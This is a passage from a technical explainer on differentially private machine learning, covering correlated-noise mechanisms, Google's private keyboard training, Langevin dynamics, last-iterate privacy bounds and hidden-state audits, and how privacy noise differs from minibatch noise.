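The sampling part depends on the current total risk, because larger prediction errors make gradients more variable. The curve therefore solves an integral equation in which the risk appears on both sides.

A simple case has a closed-form solution. Suppose the measurements are uncorrelated, each measurement and the outcome noise have variance 1, and the regression has no penalty on its parameters. The learning rate is γ/d, and the privacy noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. If the run starts with an excess risk of 1 and uses ten times as many records as parameters, the final excess risk divides as follows.

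| γ | Remaining descent | Sampling | Privacy noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.194 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.125 | 0.334 |

At γ = 0.1 the run ends before it gets close to the minimum, and at γ = 0.5 noise causes almost all of the error. Removing the privacy noise at γ = 0.5 would lower the total error by 0.167, more than the 0.125 in its column, because the error from sampling would also shrink.

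Lin and colleagues simulated a regression with 1,000 measurements and 1,500 records at three noise levels. Single runs stayed close to the predicted curves, and more noise led to a higher final risk.

The privacy half of the analysis is less certain because it relies on a conjecture that noisy SGD has the same distribution as the continuous process that approximates it. Without clipping, the privacy loss also depends on how extreme a record can be, and the researchers computed it only for pairs of records from their own data. Their privacy figures are therefore estimates for one dataset, not a worst-case guarantee.

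### Noise that cancels earlier noise

All these results assume that the noise is independent from step to step. Gradient descent does not need each gradient to be accurate, though. Starting from θ₀, it reaches

θ_t = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_t),

so the model depends only on the running sum of the gradients, also known as a prefix sum. With independent noise of variance 1 at each step, the noise in this sum has variance t. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain how to reduce it by subtracting part of the earlier noise at later steps.

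Suppose training has four steps, each on different records, and each step subtracts half of the fresh noise drawn at the previous step.

| Step | Noise added to the gradient | Noise in the running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 | z₂ − ½z₁ | z₂ + ½z₁ |
| 3 | z₃ − ½z₂ | z₃ + ½(z₁ + z₂) |
| 4 | z₄ − ½z₃ | z₄ + ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) |

If each z has variance 1, the noise in the last sum has variance 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, compared with 4 for independent noise.

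The cancellation also helps an observer. By adding half of the first noisy gradient to the second, the observer removes z₁ and obtains g₂ + ½g₁ + z₂. The first gradient is now visible a second time, at half strength and behind fresh noise. It reappears at a quarter of its strength in the third step and at an eighth in the fourth. The squares of these strengths add up to

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 1.33.

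Each z therefore needs 1.33 times the variance to give the same privacy as independent noise. The noise variance of the final sum is then 1.75 × 1.33 = 2.32, compared with 4 for independent noise. Subtracting all of the previous noise would leave only one z in each running sum, but the first gradient would reappear at full strength three more times, which would bring the variance back to 4.

The benefit grows with the number of steps. Over 100 steps, subtracting 90% of the previous noise reduces the largest variance from 100 to 10.5.

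### Matrix factorisation

The optimiser can also subtract noise from much earlier steps. To describe every possible scheme, stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix G, and let A be the square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal. The rows of AG are the running sums. For any factorisation A = BC, the algorithm releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z contains independent normal noise. Everything released can be computed from CG + Z, so the privacy guarantee depends only on C.

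If each record takes part in one step, the noise must be proportional to the length of the longest column of C, which measures how strongly one gradient appears in CG. The error in the running sums depends on the length of the longest row of B. The aim is to find a factorisation that keeps the product of these two lengths small. In the four-step example, the first column of C is 1, ½, ¼, ⅛.

For T steps, the smallest possible product lies between ln(2T + 1)/π and 1 + ln(T)/π. The table shows the largest standard deviation of the noise in any running sum, divided by the standard deviation needed to make a single gradient private.

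| Method | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 10 | 100 |
| Subtracting a fixed share of the previous noise (90% or 99%) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Best factorisation | 1.7 to 2.5 | 3.2 to 3.9 |

Correlated noise makes the running sums of gradients more accurate but individual gradients less accurate. In a simulation of 40 steps with two parameters, Pillutla and colleagues measured an average error per gradient of 1.10 with independent noise and 1.70 with correlated noise. For the running sums, the errors were 6.02 and 2.34, respectively.

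This analysis treats the gradients as fixed in advance, although in training each gradient depends on the earlier noise. Sergey Denisov and others proved in 2022 that with Gaussian noise the privacy guarantee is the same in both cases, but this is not true for every kind of noise.

An older way to correlate the noise uses a binary tree. It adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gradients, then combines a few of these noisy sums to get each running sum. For example, the sum of the first seven gradients combines a block of four, a block of two and a single gradient. Over 1,024 steps, the standard deviation of the noise in a running sum is at most 10.5, compared with 32 for independent noise and at most 3.2 for the best factorisation.

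In 2021, Peter Kairouz and others used the tree in an algorithm they named DP-FTRL, after "follow the regularised leader". That method chooses the parameters that minimise a linear function, whose coefficients are the running sum of gradients, plus a penalty on the distance from the starting point. With a squared penalty and no constraints, it makes the same updates as gradient descent. Later versions replaced the tree with an optimised factorisation, but many papers kept the name.

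Computation limits the choice of factorisation. The best factorisation combines the noise from all previous steps at every step, which is slow for a large model and a long run. The buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism approximates the ideal weights by a sum of a few decaying exponentials. It updates each exponential's contribution to the noise from its previous value, so it stores only a few vectors the size of the model. According to Pillutla and colleagues, fewer than five exponentials are often enough for nearly optimal accuracy.

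### When correlated noise helps learning

Accurate running sums do not guarantee a better model, because later gradients also correct earlier errors. Consider a quadratic loss with curvature h in some direction. With independent noise and a small learning rate, the variance of that parameter settles at about ησ²/(2h), since the gradient corrects errors more slowly where the loss is flatter. The expected excess loss is h/2 times this variance, or

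ησ²/4,

whatever the curvature. In a sufficiently long run, each flat direction therefore costs as much as a steep one, and the total is proportional to d. Correlated noise can prevent the build-up in flat directions.

In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved that correlated noise has an advantage over independent noise in linear regression, which depends on the effective dimension. The effective dimension is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest. A two-parameter model with curvatures of 1.2 and 0.04, for example, has an effective dimension of 1.03. Many problems with far more parameters than records have a low effective dimension.

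The theory has two weaknesses. The regression analysis omits clipping and sets the noise level as if every gradient had norm at most 1. This assumption is false for normally distributed data, so the algorithm analysed is not differentially private. For general convex losses, the proven one-pass bound for correlated noise is of order d^(1/4)/√(nε), which is weaker than the optimal rate.

Privacy amplification by sampling reduces the required noise most when ε is small. In that range, independent noise with sampling can give more accurate results than correlated noise without it.

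Combining correlated noise with sampling is difficult because the usual accounting relies on independent steps. Pillutla and colleagues solve this for banded factorisations, where each gradient affects only b consecutive rows of CG. The developer splits the dataset into b blocks and draws the batches from each block in turn. The guarantee is then the same as for DP-SGD with b times fewer steps and a sampling rate b times higher. Since the privacy loss per step grows roughly with the square of the sampling rate, the total privacy loss is about b times larger for the same noise. A wider band cancels more noise but reduces the benefit of sampling. For general correlations, tight accounting that is efficient to compute is still an open problem.

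### Google's keyboard

Correlated noise is most useful where a developer cannot choose random batches. Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on data from users' phones. A phone is available only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so Google cannot sample phones independently at a known rate. DP-FTRL, which uses correlated noise, can do without such sampling if there are limits on how often a phone takes part and how close together its contributions are.

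The spacing between contributions matters because the traces of nearby ones overlap. If each step in a long run subtracts half of the previous noise, two contributions at neighbouring steps have a combined squared strength of up to 4. Two that are far apart have a combined squared strength of 2.67, so they need less noise.

In the earlier system, phones computed gradients themselves and could contribute once in a set period, such as 144 hours. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, in which each phone uploads encrypted training data once. Servers decrypt the data only inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the operator cannot see into. These environments can run only programs that Google has recorded in a public log, so outsiders can check how a program adds noise.

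When all the data is available before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions as far as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round, the two systems compare as follows.

| | Earlier system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds per phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

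Both systems use correlated noise, so the lower noise multiplier comes from the better schedule. The new system also uses data from more phones. For a Japanese model, the earlier system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, favouring those that were available often or at unpopular times. The new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

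Google then tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model satisfied zCDP with ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, a value recalculated for the same type of noise. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values convert to ε of about 4.7 and 8.3. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

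Training for longer can suddenly require more noise. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 phones per round, each phone takes part at most three times in the first 5,400 rounds or so. Soon after that, some phones have to contribute a fourth time, which increases the noise needed for the whole run. Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before such a point.

The system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, far smaller than current large language models. Its guarantee also relies on current trusted execution environments, which have known security limitations. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so no benefit from random sampling can be included in the privacy accounting. Hiding which uploads are used would allow a smaller ρ with the same noise.

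## What the final model reveals: Langevin dynamics and last-iterate privacy

Developers usually publish only the final model, but step-by-step accounting adds up the privacy loss of every noisy gradient, so the stated ε grows as long as training continues. Last-iterate privacy, also called the hidden-state setting, counts only what the final model reveals. This privacy loss eventually stops growing if the training loss is convex, but for non-convex training losses, whether it stops depends on further conditions, which ordinary neural networks may not meet.

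### Noisy gradient descent as a diffusion

Langevin diffusion, named after the physicist Paul Langevin, describes a particle that slides downhill while random collisions push it about. In machine learning, the particle's position is the parameter vector θ and the height of the ground is the empirical risk F(θ):

dθ = −∇F(θ) dt + √(2τ) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, whose change over a time η is normal with variance η in each coordinate. The temperature τ sets the strength of the random motion. A computer can simulate the process approximately by holding the gradient fixed for a short time η:

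θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η∇F(θ_t) + √(2ητ) · ξ_t,

where ξ_t is a standard normal vector. This is noisy gradient descent. If the noise in the gradient has standard deviation σ, each step adds noise of size ησ to the parameters, so the temperature is τ = ησ²/2. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, it is 0.002.

After a long enough time, the particle's position has a stationary distribution, which further motion doesn't change. To find it, let p be the probability density of the position. The slope carries probability downhill at a rate p∇F, and the collisions spread it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate τ∇p. The two flows cancel when τ∇p = −p∇F, and the solution is

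p(θ) ∝ e^(−F(θ)/τ).

At τ = 0.002, a point whose loss is lower by 0.01 is about 148 (e⁵) times as likely. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, the distribution is normal with variance τ/h. The discrete algorithm's variance is larger, by about 5% when ηh = 0.1.

### The exponential mechanism

The same distribution appears in differential privacy as the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It selects one option from a set, which is useful when adding noise to the answer would make no sense. Each option θ has a score u(θ) that one record can change by at most Δ. The mechanism picks θ with probability proportional to

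e^(εu(θ)/(2Δ)).

Suppose patients vote for their preferred treatment, and three treatments receive 30, 25 and 5 votes. At ε = 0.5, the mechanism picks them with probabilities of 77.6%, 22.2% and 0.15%. Replacing one vote changes each treatment's weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

If the score is −F(θ), the exponential mechanism is the stationary distribution at temperature 2Δ/ε. When every example's loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one record changes F by at most 1/n, so a single draw from the stationary distribution is private with

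ε = 2/(nτ).

For 10,000 records and τ = 0.002, this is 0.1. The guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters or require the loss to be convex.

### One sample from a posterior

Bayesian statistics uses this distribution too. A Bayesian analyst multiplies a prior distribution over the parameters by the probability of each record to get the posterior distribution. If each record's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability and F includes the prior as regularisation, the posterior is proportional to e^(−nF(θ)). This is the stationary distribution at temperature 1/n.

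*Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) showed that one sample from the posterior is 4B-differentially private if the logarithm of each record's probability lies between −B and B. The proof is the same as for the exponential mechanism, with e^(2B) in place of e^(ε/2).

Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the share θ of people who would answer "yes", and knows that θ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The logarithm of one answer's probability lies between −2.30 and −0.11, so the theorem gives ε = 9.2. A direct calculation gives ε = 4.4, because replacing an answer changes its probability by a factor of at most 9, and 2 ln 9 = 4.4.

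To reach a smaller ε, the analyst divides the log-probabilities by a constant k, which raises the temperature and spreads out the posterior. In large samples, the resulting estimate has 1 + k times the ordinary sampling variance. In this example, ε = 1 requires k = 4.4. For 1,000 people split evenly between "yes" and "no", the standard error is then 0.037, compared with 0.016 for an average with Laplace noise. More data doesn't remove this disadvantage, because the extra variance falls only as 1/n.

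Posterior sampling is more attractive for complicated models, where the sensitivity of the fitted parameters is hard to calculate. Wang and colleagues note that, unlike objective perturbation, it allows loss functions with corners. But the guarantee covers only one sample, and Bayesian analysts often draw thousands to measure their uncertainty. By basic composition, a thousand independent samples would have a thousand times the privacy loss.

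### Why an unfinished sampler may not be private

Exact samples from a posterior are rarely available, so most software runs a random process, such as Langevin dynamics, until its distribution is close to the posterior. Wang and colleagues prove that if the difference between the two distributions is at most δ, the sample is (ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-differentially private. At ε = 1, keeping the second privacy parameter to 10⁻⁶ therefore requires a difference of at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

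For some losses, getting this close is impractical. If the loss has two valleys, the process has to cross the ridge between them many times before it visits each as often as it should. The waiting time for a crossing grows as e^(H/τ), where H is the height of the ridge. At τ = 0.002, a ridge 0.05 high multiplies the waiting time by about 70 billion. Even approximate sampling from a posterior is NP-hard in general.

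Stopping a sampler early can remove its privacy protection. Suppose a sampler starts at the non-private best fit, and at each step has a 50% chance of jumping to a fresh draw from a private distribution. After 20 steps, the chance that it has never jumped is about one in a million. After three steps, the chance is 12.5%, and if it hasn't jumped, it publishes the non-private fit exactly. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) cites simple processes that are private once they have settled but leak exponentially more before then.

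Langevin dynamics can be private before it converges, because each step adds noise. As the learning rate η shrinks, the noise per step shrinks only as √η, while a record's effect on the step shrinks as η. With small enough steps, the sampler's own noise is therefore enough to make each gradient private. Wang and colleagues proved such a guarantee for the whole sequence of parameters. However, their proof accounts for privacy loss step by step, so at a fixed temperature the total privacy loss grows with the running time ηT.

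A long run approaches a stationary distribution with a fixed ε, but a proof that the final model's privacy loss levels off has to cover every stage of training, including the steps before the process gets close to that distribution.

### Amplification by iteration

Noise added after a record's last use also helps to hide that record. Consider two runs whose parameters differ by a distance s because one record differs. From then on, both runs apply the same updates and add independent normal noise of standard deviation v to each coordinate at every step. If the updates do nothing else, the total noise after k steps has standard deviation v√k, and the Rényi divergence between the final models is

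αs²/(2kv²).

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that this bound also holds if the intermediate models stay secret and each update is a contraction, meaning it never increases the distance between two points.

A gradient step on a convex loss is a contraction if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and the learning rate η is at most 2/β. For example, in one dimension with curvature h, the step multiplies distances by |1 − ηh|, which is at most 1 when ηh is between 0 and 2.

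The proof uses a shifted divergence, which is the smallest Rényi divergence achievable by moving each point of one distribution by at most z. At the start, a shift of z = s makes the two runs identical, so the shifted divergence is zero. Contractions cannot increase it. Each addition of noise makes it possible to reduce the permitted shift by some amount a, which adds αa²/(2v²) to the bound on the divergence. Reducing the shift by s/k at each of k steps brings it to zero and adds a total of αs²/(2kv²) to the bound.

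Suppose noisy SGD passes once through 10,000 records in a fixed order and uses one record per step. Each gradient is at most L long, and the noise has standard deviation 2L. The privacy loss under replacement depends on how many noise additions follow the record's gradient, including the one in the same step:

| Record's position | Noise additions | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
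| 100th from the end | 100 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| First | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.053 |

Unlike amplification by sampling, this works even if everyone knows the order of the records. It therefore suits training across many devices, where hiding who takes part at each step would require a lot of extra communication.

The last record gets no benefit, so a guarantee that covers everyone has to use the last record's ε. Feldman and colleagues suggest ending the run on public records, which need no protection. With m public records at the end, the noise can be about √m times smaller for the same guarantee. They also show that if the number of public records is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the error from privacy can fall to about the size of the sampling error.

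The argument applies to more than gradient methods. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) requires only that the updates never increase distances, and applies the argument to private ADMM, which splits an optimisation problem into parts.

Each additional pass through the data uses every record again and leaks more about it. The 2018 analysis adds up the leakage from each pass, so its total still grows without limit.

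### Strongly convex losses

Estimating a mean shows why the total can level off. If the loss on a record x is ½(θ − x)², each step of noisy gradient descent moves the parameter a fraction η of the way to the average record and adds noise. After k more steps, a step's effect shrinks to (1 − η)^k of its original size. After many steps, the parameter is normal with mean equal to the average record and variance ησ²/(2 − η).

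Publishing this parameter is a single use of the Gaussian mechanism. Even after a run of a million steps, the privacy loss is the same as from publishing (2 − η)/η noisy gradients, or 19 gradients when η = 0.1.

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, extended this to smooth, strongly convex losses and full-batch training. They treat each step as a short stretch of diffusion and follow the Rényi divergence R between the runs on two neighbouring datasets. Let μ be the strong convexity and S the most that replacing one record can change the sum of the gradients, which is at most 2L. If R is proportional to the order α, their inequality simplifies to

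dR/dt ≤ αS²/(2τn²) − μR/2.

The first term is the rate of new leakage, caused by the difference between the two datasets' gradients. The second is the rate at which the noise erases earlier leakage, which increases with R. The two balance when R reaches 2/μ times the first term. After T steps of size η,

R ≤ αS²/(μτn²) · (1 − e^(−μηT/2)).

One of their examples has 5,000 records, η = 0.02, μ = 1, S = 4, τ = 0.0004 and α = 10. The table compares their bound on R with step-by-step accounting.

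| Steps | Step by step | Final model only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.016 |

Step-by-step accounting is tighter for about the first 160 steps, but after 10,000 steps its bound is fifty times as large as the new one. Chourasia and colleagues found a case where the true privacy loss levels off at no less than a quarter of their limit. They show that noisy gradient descent can reach the optimal error rate for these losses with about n log n gradient evaluations, whereas noisy SGD needed n² in the 2014 analysis.

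Applying their bound directly to minibatches of b records replaces n² with b², which makes the limit 10,000 times larger for batches of 100 from 10,000 records. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, obtained a much smaller limit by accounting for the random choice of batches and the noise added at steps that do not use a given record. They recommend their analysis for training that converges slowly or moderately, because step-by-step accounting gives nearly as small a limit when a run needs only a few passes.

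### Convex losses on a bounded set

Without strong convexity, a gradient step may leave the distance between two runs unchanged, so old differences need not fade. Altschuler and Talwar showed that the privacy loss still levels off if the parameters must stay in a convex set of diameter D. For smooth convex losses with gradients at most L long, noisy SGD is (α, ε)-Rényi differentially private with ε of order

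(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min(T, Dn/(Lη)).

The privacy loss grows with the number of steps T until T is about Dn/(Lη), and then stops growing. One record changes each step by at most about ηL/n on average, so two runs that differ only in that record would need roughly Dn/(Lη) steps to end up a distance D apart, at opposite ends of the set.

The proof looks only at the last R steps and has three parts:

1. Before those steps begin, the runs on the two datasets may have diverged in any way, but they are at most D apart. The proof replaces everything that happened earlier with this distance.
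2. It divides the noise in each remaining step into two independent parts with equal variance. One part hides the difference between the two datasets' gradients. By step-by-step accounting with random batches, this costs at most 16αL²R/(n²σ²).
3. Both runs now have the same updates and differ only in their starting points. The other part of the noise hides that difference through amplification by iteration, at a cost of αD²/(η²σ²R).

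A larger R increases the first term and reduces the second. The two terms are equal at R = Dn/(4Lη), where their sum is 8αLD/(nησ²) regardless of the length of the run.

Suppose L = D = 1, η = 0.1, n = 10,000 and the batch size is 100. The plateau then begins near 100,000 steps, which is 1,000 passes through the data. With noise of σ = 0.2 in the average gradient and δ = 10⁻⁶, the proof's constants give these values of ε under replacement:

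| Steps | Passes | Step by step | Final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Sharper constants would lower all these figures and could move the start of the plateau by a factor of about two.

Many private training runs end long before 1,000 passes and would gain nothing from this bound. The number of passes before the plateau is Db/(Lη), where b is the batch size, so it does not depend on the size of the dataset. Smaller batches and larger learning rates make the plateau start earlier. With strong convexity, it starts much earlier still, after about 1/(ημ) steps times a logarithmic factor, and the bounded set is unnecessary. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t, there is no plateau, but the Rényi loss grows only as √T beyond the threshold.

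Altschuler and Talwar also proved a lower bound of the same order, using a dataset in which only one record has a nonzero loss. The parameter wanders at random between the two ends of an interval unless that record is present, in which case it drifts towards one end. An observer can therefore test for the record by checking which half of the interval the parameter is in. The lower bound requires D to be at least 1,000 times ηL and the noise to be much smaller than in the worked example, so the true plateau in that example could be lower than 3.5. The corresponding diffusion has a temperature of 0.002, and its stationary distribution is private with ε = 0.1.

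### A non-convex loss that stores its history

Near the top of a ridge the curvature is negative, and a gradient step pushes nearby points apart. If h = −1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies their distance by 1.1. A small change caused by one record can determine which side of the ridge the model descends, and if the valleys are deep, later noise may never move it to the other side. Altschuler and Talwar therefore thought convexity was probably essential for a bound that levels off.

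*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss for which hiding the intermediate models gives no protection. An observer who saw every intermediate model would test for the target record by summing the log-likelihood ratios from each step. Annamalai designed the gradient so that each training step extracts the running total from the current parameters, adds the latest term and encodes the new total in the next parameters. The final model then contains everything the observer could have learned from the whole sequence.

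The rest of DP-SGD, including clipping and noise, is unchanged. Annamalai ran the algorithm many times on neighbouring datasets, and the measured ε matched the upper bound from step-by-step accounting. Keeping the intermediate models secret therefore does not guarantee a smaller ε for every loss. But nobody would train a useful model with this loss, so the result does not show how much an ordinary network leaks.

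### Audits of the final model

Earlier audits of ordinary networks had found much less leakage from the final model than the stated ε allows. They typically added a mislabelled image to the training data and checked whether the trained model had a low loss on it. This test might underestimate the leakage, because a record's gradient changes during training and rarely has the greatest possible effect.

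In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) inserted gradients directly instead. Their adversary chooses a sequence of gradients before training starts, each with norm at most the clipping norm C, and sees only the final model. The adversary knows which records are in each batch, so the audit leaves out any privacy gained from random sampling.

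When the adversary inserted a gradient of length C in the same coordinate at every step, the audit matched the step-by-step upper bound. A calculation explains this if the other records' gradients hardly affect that coordinate. Over T steps, the inserted gradients add up to TC, while the summed noise has standard deviation σC√T, where σ is now the noise multiplier. Releasing only the final model therefore gives ρ = T/(2σ²), the same as publishing all T noisy gradients. In small models the adversary had to choose the coordinate carefully, but in models with far more parameters than necessary, any coordinate worked.

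The results were less clear when the target contributed only at some steps. The crafted gradients still revealed much more than mislabelled images did, but the measured ε was below the upper bound. Cebere and colleagues then let the adversary design the loss as well, so that the other records' gradients could preserve the target's effect. This produced two cases:

- With batches that were large relative to the noise, the audit again matched the upper bound, so hiding the intermediate models gave no benefit.
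- With batches that were small relative to the noise, a gap remained. The researchers consider this strong evidence that later steps do hide earlier ones for non-convex losses, though less than for convex losses.

The evidence for small batches comes from the failure of the best known attack, and a better one could still close the gap.

### A bound without convexity

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved that the privacy loss can level off for non-convex losses too. They keep the bounded set and assume that the gradient is Hölder continuous:

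‖∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′)‖ ≤ M‖θ − θ′‖^λ, with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary smoothness. With smaller λ, the gradient can change very steeply at some points, as |θ|^(1/3) does at zero, but it cannot jump.

Their proof follows the same plan as the convex one, but allows a step to increase the distance between two runs, by a factor of at most 1 + ηM for a smooth loss. The difference that later noise must mask may therefore have grown, so that noise contributes less. With η = 0.1 and M = 1, the factor is 1.1, and noise added j steps after the chosen starting point counts only 1.1^(−2j) as much. Over any number of steps, these contributions total less than five full steps of noise. In the convex case every step counts in full, and the worked example used 25,000 steps.

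The resulting limit can be far too high to be useful. With the values from that example (n = 10,000, D = L = 1 and σ = 0.2) and full batches, the non-convex bound levels off at a ρ of about 260, compared with 0.2 in the convex case. To reduce it to 0.2, each step would have to add noise of about 0.7 to every parameter, even though the parameter set is only 1 across. The non-convex bound is still nearly five times smaller than the simplest bound that levels off, which counts only the noise in the last step.

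Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, found an earlier bound for non-convex losses, which requires either a bounded set or regularisation. According to Chien and Li, this bound depends heavily on random sampling, and with full batches it reduces to the bound from the last step's noise alone.

Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, extended this kind of analysis to training without gradients. To save memory when fine-tuning a large language model, zeroth-order optimization shifts the parameters slightly in a random direction and measures how the loss changes. Existing private versions add noise only along that direction, so the usual proof of amplification by iteration does not apply. Chien and colleagues therefore put a small part of the noise into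 every direction. In their analysis, testing more directions at each step lowers the privacy loss at a fixed level of accuracy, a benefit that step-by-step accounting does not capture.

### What remains unproved for neural networks

These results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Chien and Li explain that their theorem requires some continuity in the gradient, which rules out losses such as Annamalai's. The audit with a crafted gradient at every step is consistent even with the convex theory, under which the privacy loss can grow with every step until the run is long enough for one record to push the parameters across the whole bounded set. If the set is unbounded, drift in a flat direction can continue indefinitely.

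Ordinary networks do not clearly meet the conditions for any of the bounds that level off. DP-SGD normally places no limit on the parameters. A developer could add one, but it would have to be small enough to give a low ε and large enough to allow a good model. Many networks also use units that output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input through, and the gradient can jump where a unit switches on. Chien and Li estimated Hölder constants for a small two-layer network, but an estimate from sampled points does not prove that the condition holds everywhere. Even if it does, the constants for a whole network are likely to be large. Chien and Li suggest that analysing each layer separately might help.

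Clipping is also a problem, even for convex losses, because the proofs assume that gradients are bounded without it. Clipping can turn a contraction into an update that pushes some points apart, and Chien and Li say it is an open question when a clipped update remains a contraction.

A developer who trains an ordinary network with DP-SGD therefore still has to report the step-by-step ε, even if nobody else sees the intermediate models.

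## How privacy noise differs from the noise already in SGD

Ordinary SGD is already noisy because it picks each minibatch at random. Developers sometimes add more noise to help the optimiser explore, as in Langevin dynamics. DP-SGD adds noise to protect privacy.

| | Minibatch noise | Exploration noise | Privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Random choice of examples | Random numbers added to the gradient | Random numbers added to the sum of clipped gradients |
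| Covariance | That of the examples' gradients, divided by the batch size | Usually equal in all directions | Equal in all directions |
| Scale | Shrinks as the examples' gradients become more alike | Chosen by the developer, often falling over time | Clipping norm times noise multiplier |
| Depends on the data? | Yes | Usually not | No |

### Minibatch noise follows the data

A minibatch's average gradient differs from the full gradient only because the examples' gradients differ from one another, so minibatch noise lies in the span of those gradients. With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, that span has at most 1,000 dimensions at any one step, whereas privacy noise is spread across all million dimensions.

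For linear regression with one record per step, Lin and colleagues approximate the covariance of the two noises together by

(mean squared error) · Σ + σ²I,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements (taken to have mean zero) and I is the identity matrix. Suppose one measurement has variance 1 and another has variance 0.01. When the mean squared error is 4, the minibatch noise has variance 4 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second. If training reduces the error to 0.25, these fall to 0.25 and 0.0025. The privacy noise keeps the same variance σ² in both directions throughout.

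The two kinds of noise also produce different final models. For linear regression with more records than parameters, *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) shows that minibatch noise spreads the parameters equally in every direction. A thousand directions with curvature 0.001 then add only as much to the loss, in total, as one direction with curvature 1. With constant privacy noise, each flat direction eventually adds as much to the loss as a steep one.

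### Why random batches do not make SGD private

Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression to 10,000 patients, one of whom has a diagnosis that nobody else has. The model has a weight for this diagnosis. All weights start at zero, and there is no weight decay, which would shrink every weight slightly at each step. On one example, the gradient for this weight is

(p − y) · x,

where p is the predicted probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0), and x is 1 for this patient and 0 for everyone else.

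The weight stays at exactly zero until a batch includes the patient. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and p = 0.5, that batch moves it by 0.0005. Later batches cannot cancel this change. Because p always lies strictly between 0 and 1, every batch that includes the patient moves the weight in the same direction, up if y = 1 and down if y = 0. Anyone who sees the final weight can tell whether the patient was in the data and, if so, what their outcome was.

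Random batches affect only when the weight moves and by how much. If training shuffles the data and completes at least one epoch, the probability of a nonzero weight is 1 with the patient in the data and 0 without, so the definition of differential privacy fails for every ε and every δ below 1. With Poisson sampling at a rate of 1%, the patient's record has a 0.004% chance of being in none of the first 1,000 batches, so δ would have to be at least 0.99996 for the definition to hold.

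DP-SGD makes the distributions of this weight with and without the patient overlap. With a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weight, whether or not the patient is in the data. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the total noise grows to 0.032. The patient takes part in about ten steps and can move the weight by at most 0.001 in each, or about 0.01 in total. An observer who guesses from this weight alone whether the patient was in the data, with equal false positive and false negative rates, would be wrong at least 44% of the time.

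Random batches reduce ε in DP-SGD only by amplifying the protection of the Gaussian noise. Starting the weight at a secret random value would also help in this example, because the starting value stays in the released weight and masks the patient's contribution. With weight decay, however, the starting value would fade from the weight during training, while the patient's data would keep affecting it.

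Minibatch noise can also disappear for all weights at once. If a model fits every example exactly under a squared loss, every example's gradient is zero, so the average over any batch is zero too. In linear regression with more parameters than records, SGD started from zero with a small enough learning rate converges to the exact fit with the shortest parameter vector, whichever batches it draws. The result is effectively deterministic, and a deterministic method cannot be private unless it ignores its data.

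### Measuring the intrinsic privacy of SGD

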